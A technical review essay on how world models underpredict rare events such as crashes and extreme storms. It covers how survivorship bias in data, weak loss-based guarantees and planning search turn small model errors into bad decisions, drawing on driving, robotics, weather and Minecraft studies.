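A world model can generate too few crashes because training gave the recorded crashes too little weight, or because the data contained none. The output looks the same in both cases. If the data include 10 crashes among 100,000 recorded decisions, developers can increase the weight of each crash in the loss, but this doesn't help when there are no crashes to reweight.

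In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place these two faults at different stages of a system. Under "data and observations" they list coverage as something to protect and omission as a way to fail, with long-tail scenes as an example. Under "dynamics and imagination" they list missed branches of the future, with a rare hazard as an example. They ask for checks on the data's coverage and origin at the data stage, and for prediction errors broken down by type of situation at the dynamics stage.

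Driving data often have a more awkward gap than plain rarity. Let $p$ be the true probability of a crash in some situation, and suppose that a dataset keeps crashes at $r$ times the rate at which it keeps safe endings. The crash's frequency in the dataset, $q$, then satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = r\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ = 1/10,000 and $r$ = 1/100, $q$ is about 1 in 1,000,000. A model that gives the crash this probability underestimates it by a factor of 100, as in the running example, but here the model has the best possible average score on its data. More recordings from the same source make the estimate more precise but don't correct it. If developers know $r$ and it is greater than zero, they can restore the true odds by giving each recorded crash a weight of $1/r$.

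### Driving models that avoid the crash

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe this problem in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026). Datasets such as nuScenes and NAVSIM contain dangerous moments, but the drivers recording the data resolve most conflicts before anyone gets hurt. A model trained on such data learns what follows a dangerous moment only from the cases that ended well.

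The researchers tested two existing latent diffusion models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a collection of real accidents. Each model received one frame and the camera car's actual future path, but no information about how other road users would move. The predictions started about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before the collision, with one 25-frame video generated from each starting point. The researchers then judged by eye whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had generated it.

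Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Both did worse from earlier starts, but the half-second result is the most informative because the future is hardly uncertain by then.

The formula shows how a model could reach Vista's figure without any fault in its training. If a collision is 99% certain and the dataset keeps crashes at a thousandth of the rate of escapes, the recorded odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 1 to 10, and a perfectly trained model would generate a crash 9% of the time. Nobody has measured $r$ for these datasets, so the match with Vista's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that selective recording can make a model underpredict crashes even when the visual evidence for one is strong.

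The researchers also sorted the videos without a collision by how the crash was avoided. Most often, the camera car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down. In another common group, the gap between the vehicles stopped closing, or the scene froze or became incoherent. These two groups made up nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the rest, the other road user swerved, changed speed or faded away. In one scene where a van crosses the road, Vista made the van vanish and GEM stopped the camera car.

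The training data plausibly explain the first of these patterns. Human drivers brake when a van pulls out, so the recordings nearly always show the driver's car slowing in that situation. The model has few examples that separate the danger from the driver's response, and it may add braking even when given a path without it. This is a serious error for a planner, because the model then evaluates a safer action than the one the planner proposed.

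### The neutral world model

The Wisconsin researchers built their own model, which they call the neutral world model, on Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained video generator. They trained it on 7,700 ordinary clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash. After they repeated clips with turns five times to balance the manoeuvres, crashes made up 41% of the training samples.

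Training has two stages. In the first, the generator learns from both datasets with the usual squared error on denoised latents. In the second, the researchers freeze the generator and train an added branch that takes in the car's path and, optionally, boxes around other road users. The loss in this stage gives extra weight to the latent positions inside the boxes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(s)\sum_{i} (1 + q_i \bar{A}_i)\,(\hat{z}_i - z_i)^2\Big].$$

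Here $i$ indexes positions in the compressed video, $\lambda(s)$ is a weight that depends on the noise level $s$, and $\bar{A}_i$ measures how strongly the boxes affect position $i$. The switch $q_i$ is 1 where the model receives the boxes and 0 where it doesn't. Every position has a weight of at least one, so the background still counts.

The test on accidents used no boxes, so the model had to work out for itself how the other vehicles would move:

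| Videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s before a real collision (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Ordinary MM-AU clips (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Ordinary nuScenes clips (100) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The ordinary MM-AU clips are a useful control because a model could score well on the accident clips by generating a crash whenever footage looks like MM-AU. The gap between 86% and 8% rules that out as the main explanation. On standard measures of video quality in routine driving, the neutral model did about as well as the other two or better.

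"Neutral" is too strong a word for these numbers. Suppose that 1 situation in 10,000 is half a second from a crash, and that the model generates a false collision in 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 situations, it would generate about 0.86 real collisions and 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its collisions would be real. The false rate is also uncertain, since one false collision in 100 clips is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The researchers started with a dataset that had too few crashes and trained on one that had far too many, at 41%. That makes the model better at recognising an imminent collision, but its samples don't give the probability of one in ordinary traffic. The sampling procedure distorts the samples further by multiplying the difference between the model's prediction and the original video generator's by a factor that rises from 1 to 9 over the clip.

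A planner that compares two actions may not need exact probabilities. To test this, the researchers took 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving policies proposed different paths. The benchmark scored one path above 0.9 and the other below 0.2, and each policy proposed the better path in half the scenes. The world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed reward formula selected one based on safety, progress and comfort. The selected paths scored an average of 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the neutral model's. Always selecting the better path would have scored 0.959. Since the worse paths all scored between 0 and 0.2, the neutral model must have led to the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes, and Vista in 58% to 66%.

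They also drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials and compared the models' choices with the human driver's. While the dummy was crossing, the neutral model led to braking at all 30 decision points, and Vista at only 9. Before the dummy moved, Vista was right every time, while the neutral model led to braking too early at 3 of 30 points. They made the comparison afterwards on recorded images, because the neutral model needs about 23 seconds to generate one clip.

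### How much comes from the data

The neutral model differs from Vista and GEM in its data, loss and sampling, and the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of each on the accident test results. The researchers trained a version without the box weights, but they used it only to measure how closely generated vehicles and pedestrians follow prescribed boxes. The full model did better, especially for pedestrians.

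Most of the gain probably comes from the data. The box weights act only in the second stage, after the generator has already learned from thousands of crashes. The published formula also makes their effect small, unless the code scales the weights differently. The researchers scale $\bar{A}$ so that its squared values sum to one over the 64,000 positions in each channel of a clip. If a vehicle covers 4 by 4 positions in all 25 frames and affects them equally, each of its 400 positions gets a weight of 1.05.

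Crash outcomes may not account for all of the data's effect, though. The neutral model was also trained on thousands of MM-AU videos with the same cameras and the same method of estimating the car's path, so it may follow those paths better. A version trained on nuScenes and MM-AU's 1,745 ordinary clips, without any crashes, would show how much of the gain comes from these shared cameras and methods.

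In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of FourCastNet, a deterministic weather model trained to minimise its average forecast error, and varied only the training data. (A gray swan is an event that is possible but too rare to appear in the record.) They trained one copy on the full archive and another on the archive without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes. For two more, they removed those storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested every copy on category 5 storms.

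All the copies forecast global weather about equally well, so average accuracy did not reveal the gap in training data. But the copy trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. It had trained on plenty of weaker cyclones but did not extrapolate from them. The copies that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin kept some skill there, which suggests that they could apply what they had learned from strong storms in other basins. In a follow-up on Dubai's record rainfall of 2024, Sun and colleagues call generalizing from weaker events "extrapolation" and generalizing from other regions "translocation".

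Translocation is encouraging for driving, because crashes recorded by other people's dashcams may teach a model something about a fleet that has never crashed. The trials with the dummy also suggest this, since the neutral model had no training data from that van. But near misses may be as poor a substitute for crashes as weak cyclones were for strong ones.

Learned models can do well on strong storms when the archive does contain them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models beat a leading physics-based ensemble on CRPS by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But the intensities they predicted stayed close to those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, even after fine-tuning on a different set of analyses. If strong storms are weaker in an archive than they were in reality,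 a model trained on it may well predict storms that are too weak.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested data and loss in separate steps for robots in *WorldGuide*. Their world model is a joint-embedding predictor, trained on the absolute error between predicted and actual embeddings plus a regulariser. A robot that closes its gripper slightly beside a cup and then lifts makes almost the same movements as one that picks the cup up. A model trained only on successful demonstrations may therefore predict success for both.

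To get failures, they disturbed the controls and object positions in simulators, and also kept the failed attempts of half-trained policies, which tend to go wrong at subtler points. For one benchmark, LIBERO, this gave 2,000 failures to go with 2,000 successes. After pretraining on the mixture, they matched each success with a similar-looking failure of the same task and added a contrastive loss that pushes the two predicted futures apart. Finally they froze the world model and used it as a reward to train the robot's policy. The policy's success rates show what each step added:

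| World model used to train the policy | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, randomised | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| The same, plus contrastive loss | 85.7% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 72.0% | 64.8% |

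Adding failures to the data raised success by 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the contrastive loss raised it by another 0.6 to 2.7. The loss made the larger difference in every column, but it needs failures in the data, so it isn't an alternative to adding them. A one-centimetre gap between gripper and cup, like a small object in an image, contributes little to average prediction error, even if the dataset contains many such gaps. Liu and colleagues found that plain prediction error distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, even in the embeddings of the model trained on both.

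The gains on real robots are less certain. The policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials (18.3%), compared with 7 of 60 (11.7%) for each of two competitors.

### Coverage gaps and hallucinated futures

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that when a world model generates a plausible but false future, the usual cause is poor coverage of that region of states and actions in the training data, more than the architecture. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated control tasks, largely following the Dreamer 4 recipe, and kept the simulators running so they could compare any prediction with what would have happened.

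They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- A perceptual hallucination arises in the tokenizer before any prediction. Given a maze it has never seen, the tokenizer may put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the dynamics model ignores the action and generates a typical future. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling the actions and checking whether the prediction error changes.
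- A scene-diverging hallucination is an impossible event during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The action-marginalised kind resembles Vista and GEM's habit of slowing a car that should have kept going.

Three signals predict these errors without labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent $\hat{z}$ into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change, $u_r = \|\hat{z} - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat{z}))\|$. The second measures how much the estimate of the clean frame moves between denoising steps, and the third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. Fast scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, all three tracked the actual rollout error.

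These signals may fail under survivorship bias. A model that has learned from thousands of near misses that the van always stops can generate the same safe future from every seed, with a clean image and stable denoising. The training data cover such scenes well and lack only the collisions. Computing the signals on the 91 accident scenes in which Vista generated no collision could test this.

Hansen and Wang tried two repairs. The simpler one was to sample all 200 tasks equally during training. The 20 tasks with the most frames supply 26% of the data and the 20 with the fewest supply only 0.7%. Equal sampling gives each group 10% of the samples, a fourteenfold increase for the smallest tasks. It lowered all three signals and improved rollouts without requiring extra resources, and it worked better than reweighting the loss. But it doesn't make rare events more common within a task or add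 events that were never recorded.

The other repair is to collect new data. The world model rolls out several candidate action sequences, and the agent picks the one with the highest predicted hallucination and carries it out in the real simulator. With as few as 50 such trajectories, the model adapted to tasks it had never seen, and the data were nearly as useful as data collected by people.

### Training a policy to find the model's errors

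Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, use actual errors instead of predicted ones. Their world model is a video diffusion transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, which learns by flow matching. They first train it on recordings of people looking for caves in the game Minecraft. Then a loop begins:

1. A policy plays the real game, starting out as a copy of a policy pretrained to imitate human players.
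2. The world model receives the opening frames and the policy's actions, and predicts the rest.
3. A score compares the prediction with the real game. It combines the error in the latents, the error in the motion between frames, and any change in the latent error since the last check, so that trajectories lose priority once the model has learned them.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to reach higher scores, minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original human-like policy.
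5. A buffer stores the trajectories by score, and the world model trains on an equal mix of these and the original recordings.

Any model improves with further training on fresh data, so Güzel and colleagues also ran the loop with the human-like policy held fixed. This baseline used the same number of updates and the same mix of old and new data, but nothing in it searched for errors. They then tested all the models on 300 clips of people doing three other Minecraft tasks:

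| Error (lower is better) | Before the loop | Fixed human-like policy | Error-seeking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, all clips | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Motion, all clips | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Latent, hardest 10% | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Motion, hardest 10% | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |

On the hardest clips, of which there were only 30, training on more ordinary play (the baseline) accounts for 72% of the total improvement in motion error and 83% of that in latent error. The search for errors reduced motion error by a further 7% and latent error by a further 1.6%.

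PROWL helped more on other tests. On trajectories that other error-seeking policies had found, a version with a stronger penalty cut the latent error by 5.8% relative to the baseline. On a perceptual measure at frame 200 of a long rollout, the baseline's images were no closer to the real ones than before the loop, while PROWL's distance was 6.7% lower. Across 27 combinations of actions that neither the recordings nor the baseline contained, the motion error fell by 9.1%. But Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once and reported different settings for different tests, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

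The strength of the KL penalty was critical. With a coefficient of 0.5, the policy learned to score highly by swinging the camera about. Late in training, its camera moved roughly twice as fast as under the stronger penalties of 1 and 1.5. The error in the buffer stayed high, and this setting contributed none of the 27 new combinations. A stronger penalty prevents the camera swinging, but it also keeps the policy away from things that people seldom do, some of which may lead to the worst outcomes.

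PROWL also chooses trajectories after seeing how they ended, which can distort probabilities. Suppose a waiting van pulls out 1 time in 10, and the model usually predicts that it stays. The trajectories in which it pulls out have the largest errors, so they fill the buffer, and the model learns that vans pull out far more often than they do. This is survivorship bias in reverse, with an $r$ above one. Hansen and Wang's method avoids it by choosing the actions before anyone knows the outcome, so the van still pulls out 1 time in 10 in the new data. The difference matters a lot in traffic, where other drivers' intentions are hidden, but little in a game or a robot simulator where the state and actions nearly determine what happens next. The drawback of choosing beforehand is that rare events can take many attempts to observe. If a crash has a probability of 1 in 10,000 even under the riskiest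 action worth trying, the agent needs about 10,000 attempts to see one.

### Cases that nobody can stage

Both of these methods need an environment in which failure does little harm. Real hurricanes can't be rerun, so Hakim and Agrawal (2026) alter recorded ones in *Gray Swan Factory*. They take a differentiable weather model, define a loss that measures the distance from a chosen extreme outcome, and adjust the starting conditions by gradient descent. Small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms for four other Atlantic hurricanes, and they list synthetic training data among the uses.

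Such a storm is only as believable as the model that produced it, and a model trained on the same archive may be wrong about the storms the archive lacks, as FourCastNet was. The method also shows that an outcome is reachable without giving its probability, so a developer who adds these storms to a training set still has to decide how often they should appear. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) addresses frequency more directly by combining a learned emulator with a physical climate model and an algorithm that concentrates the simulations on rare events. Such algorithms record how much they oversample each simulation, so researchers can correct for it and recover the event's probability under the physical model.

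## How planning makes rare model errors common

An agent can choose between a cautious action that always earns 9 and a fast action that earns 10 but risks a crash with a penalty of 100,000. The crash's true probability is 1 in 10,000, so its expected penalty is 10 and the fast action is worth 0. A world model that gives the crash a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 puts the expected penalty at 0.1 and values the fast action at 9.9. An agent that maximises predicted reward will therefore take the fast action every time, and on average it will earn 9 less per decision than it would by taking the cautious action.

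This error adds only 0.00036 nats per decision to the model's loss. The loss can also rank a model that leads to the wrong choice above one that leads to the right choice. A model that gives the crash a probability of 1 in 100 adds 26 times as much loss, but it values the fast action at −990, so the agent chooses correctly. The agent chooses wrongly only if the model gives the crash a probability below 1 in 100,000.

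### What a low prediction loss guarantees

The usual argument for training on prediction loss is that a model with a small enough loss must value every policy almost correctly. This argument uses the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. If rewards span a range $R$, the expected rewards under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $R \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. For the fast action, the distance is 0.000099 and the range is 100,000, so the bound is 9.9, which equals the model's error.

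The simulation lemma extends this to many steps. Let $V$ be the expected sum of a policy's rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards with range $R$ it becomes

$$\big|V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{P}, P)\big],$$

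where $\hat P$ and $P$ are the model's and the real distribution over the next state. The average runs over the states and actions that policy $\pi$ visits inside the model. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, known as the effective horizon, enters twice because a wrong prediction can change all later rewards and because the model can make one at every step.

Maximum likelihood minimises KL divergence, not total variation, so the argument also needs Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the combined result:

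$$\big|V_{\text{model}}(\pi) - V_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{model}}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\pi}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ bounds the model's average KL error on the states and actions in the data, and $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds the KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

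The square root makes this guarantee very weak for rare events. If a crash becomes 100 times rarer and the model's relative error stays the same, the total variation distance and the KL divergence both shrink by a factor of 100, but Pinsker's limit shrinks only by a factor of 10. For the fast action, Pinsker's limit is 0.0134, about 136 times the actual distance, so the limit on the reward error is about 1,340 instead of 9.9.

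The cost of the crash then multiplies the whole expression, however rare the crash is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest cost of 100,000 and a model error of 0.00036 nats, the first term alone allows an error of 27 million, which is more than the discounted cost of 10 million that a car would accumulate by crashing at every step.

To trust a predicted 9.9 over a certain 9, an engineer must know that the error is below 0.9. Pinsker's inequality guarantees this only if the KL divergence is below about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. The exact formula for a single rare event raises the limit to 0.000014 nats, which is still 26 times smaller than the penalty for the misjudged crash.

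Tightening the simulation lemma would not help much. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the best possible bound and shows that the original lemma is its tightest linear approximation for small model errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the training objective, for example from losses that account for the consequences of an error.

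### Searching for the best plan finds the model's errors

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate plans has a falsely high predicted return, higher than that of any sound plan. In tests on randomly chosen plans, the model will be reliable 99.9% of the time. But a planner that draws 1,000 independent candidates and carries out the one with the highest predicted return will draw at least one of these overestimated plans with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and whenever it does, it will carry one out.

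PlaNet's cross-entropy search draws its first 1,000 candidate plans independently, then draws each later round from a distribution fitted to the best 100 plans of the round before. This can dampen a model error or amplify it. If the model overrates a single plan, that plan moves the distribution's mean only a hundredth of the way toward itself. But if 1 in 20 candidates shares the same error, those 50 plans make up half of the best 100, and the next round concentrates on them.

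PlaNet's search also favours lucky rollouts. It simulates each candidate only once, so a 12-step plan that always takes the fast action has a predicted return of 120 unless that one simulation includes a crash. With a perfect model, about one simulation in 800 would include one. The cautious plan has a return of 108, so nearly all of the best 100 candidates will be fast plans, and in this case a more accurate model would not improve the choice. Distinguishing a true value of 0 from 9 would take about 49,000 simulated decisions per action. A critic like Dreamer's can in principle average over that many.

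Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, calculate how far the real cost of a plan chosen by search exceeds its predicted cost. They treat predicted cost as real cost plus an error. If $N$ candidates have about the same real cost and their errors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, the plan with the lowest predicted cost has a real cost about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ higher than predicted. The gap is $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. It grows slowly with $N$ when errors are Gaussian, but if errors exceed $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, the largest is typically around 10 among 1,000 candidates and around 100 among a million.

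Jia and colleagues then tested when this happens in practice. They used two non-variational models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which predict the features that a frozen image network extracts. Both plan with CEM and score a plan by the distance between its predicted final features and those of a goal image. Each task came with a known solution. When the planner failed, they computed the model's predicted distance for that solution. If it was smaller than the distance for every candidate, the search had missed a plan that the model scored better. Otherwise, the model had scored a bad plan at least as well as a good one.

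On 112 robot-arm tasks from the Metaworld simulator, DINO-WM failed 67 times, and every failure was a ranking failure. The planner's choices had a typical predicted cost of 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost was zero. The cost computed from the images the robot actually reached was lower for a success than for a failure with probability 0.94. When the cost was computed from the model's predictions, that probability was 0.54, barely better than chance. Searching four times as many candidates lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43.

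More search can still help. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the search had missed the solution in 17 of DINO-WM's 20 failures on the development tasks. On a separate set of 96 episodes, quadrupling the search raised successes from 62 to 70. Jia and colleagues then made the model worse by storing its predictor at lower precision, changing nothing else. The share of failures due to wrong rankings rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. A larger search therefore helps as long as the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans.

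In two studies, the error grew during a single search. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, ran CEM on LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding predictor by Maes and colleagues. In one PushT example, the search reached a lower predicted cost than the expert's actions (4.40 against 4.75), while its largest action grew to 2.3 times the expert's largest. *CriticJEPA* (2026) studied a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent. Over up to 90 steps, the predicted error kept falling, but optimism, the gap between predicted and actual results, rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Some planners counter this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted return.

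### Policies that change which states matter

An agent like Dreamer, which learns a policy in imagination, does not search when it acts, but its training selects for model errors much as search does. Each update makes actions with high predicted returns more likely, including actions whose returns the model overestimates.

Suppose the recorded drivers took the fast action in 1 decision out of 100. The data then contain one crash per million decisions, and the model's error adds only 0.0000036 nats to its average loss. A policy trained inside this model learns to take the fast action every time. The crash rate rises to 1 in 10,000 decisions, and the situation where the model is wrong now comes up at every decision.

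The second term in the bound from Wei and colleagues covers this. The KL divergence between the new policy and the recorded one is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, so that term alone allows an error of 6 billion. They point out that engineers could keep the term small by keeping the new policy close to the recorded one, but that training is usually meant to improve on the recorded policy quickly.

If the agent keeps collecting data, as Dreamer does, the model can eventually correct the error. But it learns the crash rate only from crashes, and the agent crashes about once in every 10,000 fast actions. If the data are fixed, nothing corrects the error.

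### Errors that build up over a rollout

In a rollout, an early error carries over into later steps. Suppose that a difference between two states can grow by at most a factor $L$ per step and that every prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

which matches the growth rate that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives. Over the 16 steps of a DreamerV3 rollout, the bound is about 8 times the one-step error for $L = 0.9$, 16 times for $L = 1$ and 87 times for $L = 1.2$. The environment therefore matters a great deal. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data and the model, and found that the system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on the error.

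Lin and Zhao (2026), in *CARE-WM*, measured how prediction error builds up in LeWorldModel. On PushT, the model's mean squared error in latent space was 0.00135 when it predicted from real images. After five rounds of feeding its predictions back in, the error was 0.0373, about 28 times as large. When they also trained the predictor on its own outputs, the error after five rounds fell by a third and the error on real images hardly changed.

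For rare events, errors in probability matter more than errors in position, and they multiply. Suppose a crash requires a van to pull out (1 in 10), the road to be wet at that point (1 in 20) and the brakes to respond late (1 in 50), for a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. If the model puts each of these probabilities five times too low, it gives the crash a probability of 1 in 1,250,000.

### Planning for the worst outcomes

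A planner can account for severe accidents by optimizing CVaR instead of expected reward, which means picking the action with the best mean over, say, its worst 5% of outcomes. For the fast action, the true mean over that 5% is −190, but the model predicts 8. The cautious action still scores 9, so the planner chooses correctly here even with the faulty model.

This works because CVaR over the worst 5% equals the lowest expected reward under any distribution that gives no outcome more than 20 times its probability in the model. The planner therefore allows for crashes being up to 20 times as likely as predicted, and a factor of just over 10 is enough to rule out the fast action. But this protection depends on the model's estimate of the crash probability. If the estimate is 1 in a billion, the predicted CVaR is 9.998 and the planner takes the fast action. If the estimate is zero, the planner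 takes the fast action whatever fraction it uses.

CVaR magnifies the model's errors along with the risk. The model's error about the fast action is 9.9 in expected reward, 198 in CVaR over the worst 5% and 990 over the worst 1%. A smaller fraction also leaves fewer recorded examples from which to estimate CVaR. When outcomes vary in size, a model whose tail is too light also understates how bad the worst ones are. Searching over many plans makes the problem worse, because the model predicts an excellent CVaR for a plan whose dangers it omits.

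Sampling adds a more practical problem. Suppose the planner estimates CVaR from the worst 50 of 1,000 simulated decisions. With the faulty model, only one in 1,000 such estimates includes a crash, and the rest give the fast action a perfect 10. Even with a perfect model, about 90% of estimates include no crash.

### Objective mismatch

If prediction loss is a poor guide to decisions, it should correlate weakly with reward across trained models. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which gave the problem its name. Their models had no latent variables. Each was a neural network, or a small ensemble of them, trained by maximum likelihood to predict a distribution over the next state. A CEM planner used the model to choose actions.

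One study compared the likelihood that each model assigned to held-out data with the reward a controller earned using that model, for 1,000 models of cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 2,400 of half-cheetah (making a two-legged figure run). On data from expert trajectories, models with higher likelihood tended to earn the controller more reward. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data spread over all of it. Much of that space is irrelevant to a good controller, so a model's likelihood can rise there without improving any decision. On cartpole, the reward was also highest at a very different point in training from when the validation loss was lowest.

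They then tried to build a model that had a good likelihood but led to poor control. They started from a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward dropped to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. Such models therefore exist close to good ones, though nothing in ordinary training particularly favors them.

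Studies from 2026 found that one-step accuracy is also only weakly related to planning success in joint-embedding models. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) fine-tuned such a model and tested its planning after every epoch. The first epoch improved one-step accuracy by 32% and planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints, accuracy improved by another 15%, but one-step error and planning success were almost uncorrelated (−0.010).

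Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, compared many models on a task in which a robot arm moves cubes. The models' ranking by prediction loss agreed only moderately with their ranking by success (rank correlation 0.50). Success correlated more strongly (0.81) with how accurately a small network could recover the robot's action from the encoded images before and after it. If two actions lead to nearly the same latent state, a planner can hardly choose between them, even if the model's predictions are excellent on average.

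### Accurate predictions with a misleading cost

Planning can also fail when the predictions are right, if the planner scores them badly. The clearest evidence comes from TwoRoom, a simulation in which an agent moves between two rooms through a door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, retrained LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and compared three versions whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions did better when the goal was 25 steps away, but at 100 steps the least accurate version did best, and the other two ended up farther from the goal than an agent that moved at random.

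In a follow-up, Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, traced this to the planning cost, the squared distance between the predicted latent and that of the goal image. In his most accurate model, this distance rose with real distance only up to about 80 units and declined slightly beyond 120, so the planner could lower its cost by moving away from the goal. The table compares four versions, with one-step error measured relative to a prediction that nothing moves:

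| Version | One-step error | Rank correlation of latent and real distance | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, early run A | 0.829 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Singh, early run B | not given | 0.85 | 66% |
| Singh, corrected | 0.116 | 0.45 | 26% |
| Original release | 0.410 | 0.42 | 14% |

Ranking the models by success gives the same order as ranking them by the quality of their distance measure. Singh also says that success falls as accuracy rises, but the most accurate version does better than the original release, so the table shows only that accuracy does not predict the models' order of success.

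To test the explanation, he left the model unchanged and replaced the cost function with one from a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two recorded images were. With this learned cost, the corrected version reached 98% of the distant goals instead of 26%. On the original release, a simpler cost based on decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, while the learned cost raised it only to 34%, because that model's imagined states differed too much from the real ones on which the cost had been trained. These results come from one small environment and one training run per version.

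*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) attributes the same weakness to compounding error. Its model predicts several steps in one jump, which raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 36% to 68%, although that figure uses the best of three planners for each setting. Singh's result makes this explanation doubtful, because his model's error 75 steps ahead was still only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The planner normally looks only 25 steps ahead, so longer jumps may have helped by bringing the goal within its range.

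Experiments with perfect predictions support this. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the model with the real simulator on sixteen Metaworld tasks, and planning still failed when the goal lay beyond the five steps the planner simulated. *IMWM* (2026) also substituted the real simulator, keeping the cost function and search budget unchanged, and success barely improved.

PlaNet and Dreamer predict rewards instead of measuring distance to a goal image, so they do not have this fault. Their corresponding risk is that the reward predictor gives too small a penalty for a crash the model has correctly predicted.

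### When better predictions do help

Accuracy still matters. In smooth tasks where the agent observes the full state and no single outcome dominates the reward, a small prediction error usually means a small decision error. *Live in the Moment* (2022) compared two ways of training a model for simulated robots that hop, run and walk. Fitting the model to the states that the current policy visits gave lower one-step errors and better policies than fitting it to all past data equally. In Lin and Zhao's experiments, their full method cut the error after five rounds from 0.0373 to 0.0072 and raised success on PushT from 84% to 97%.

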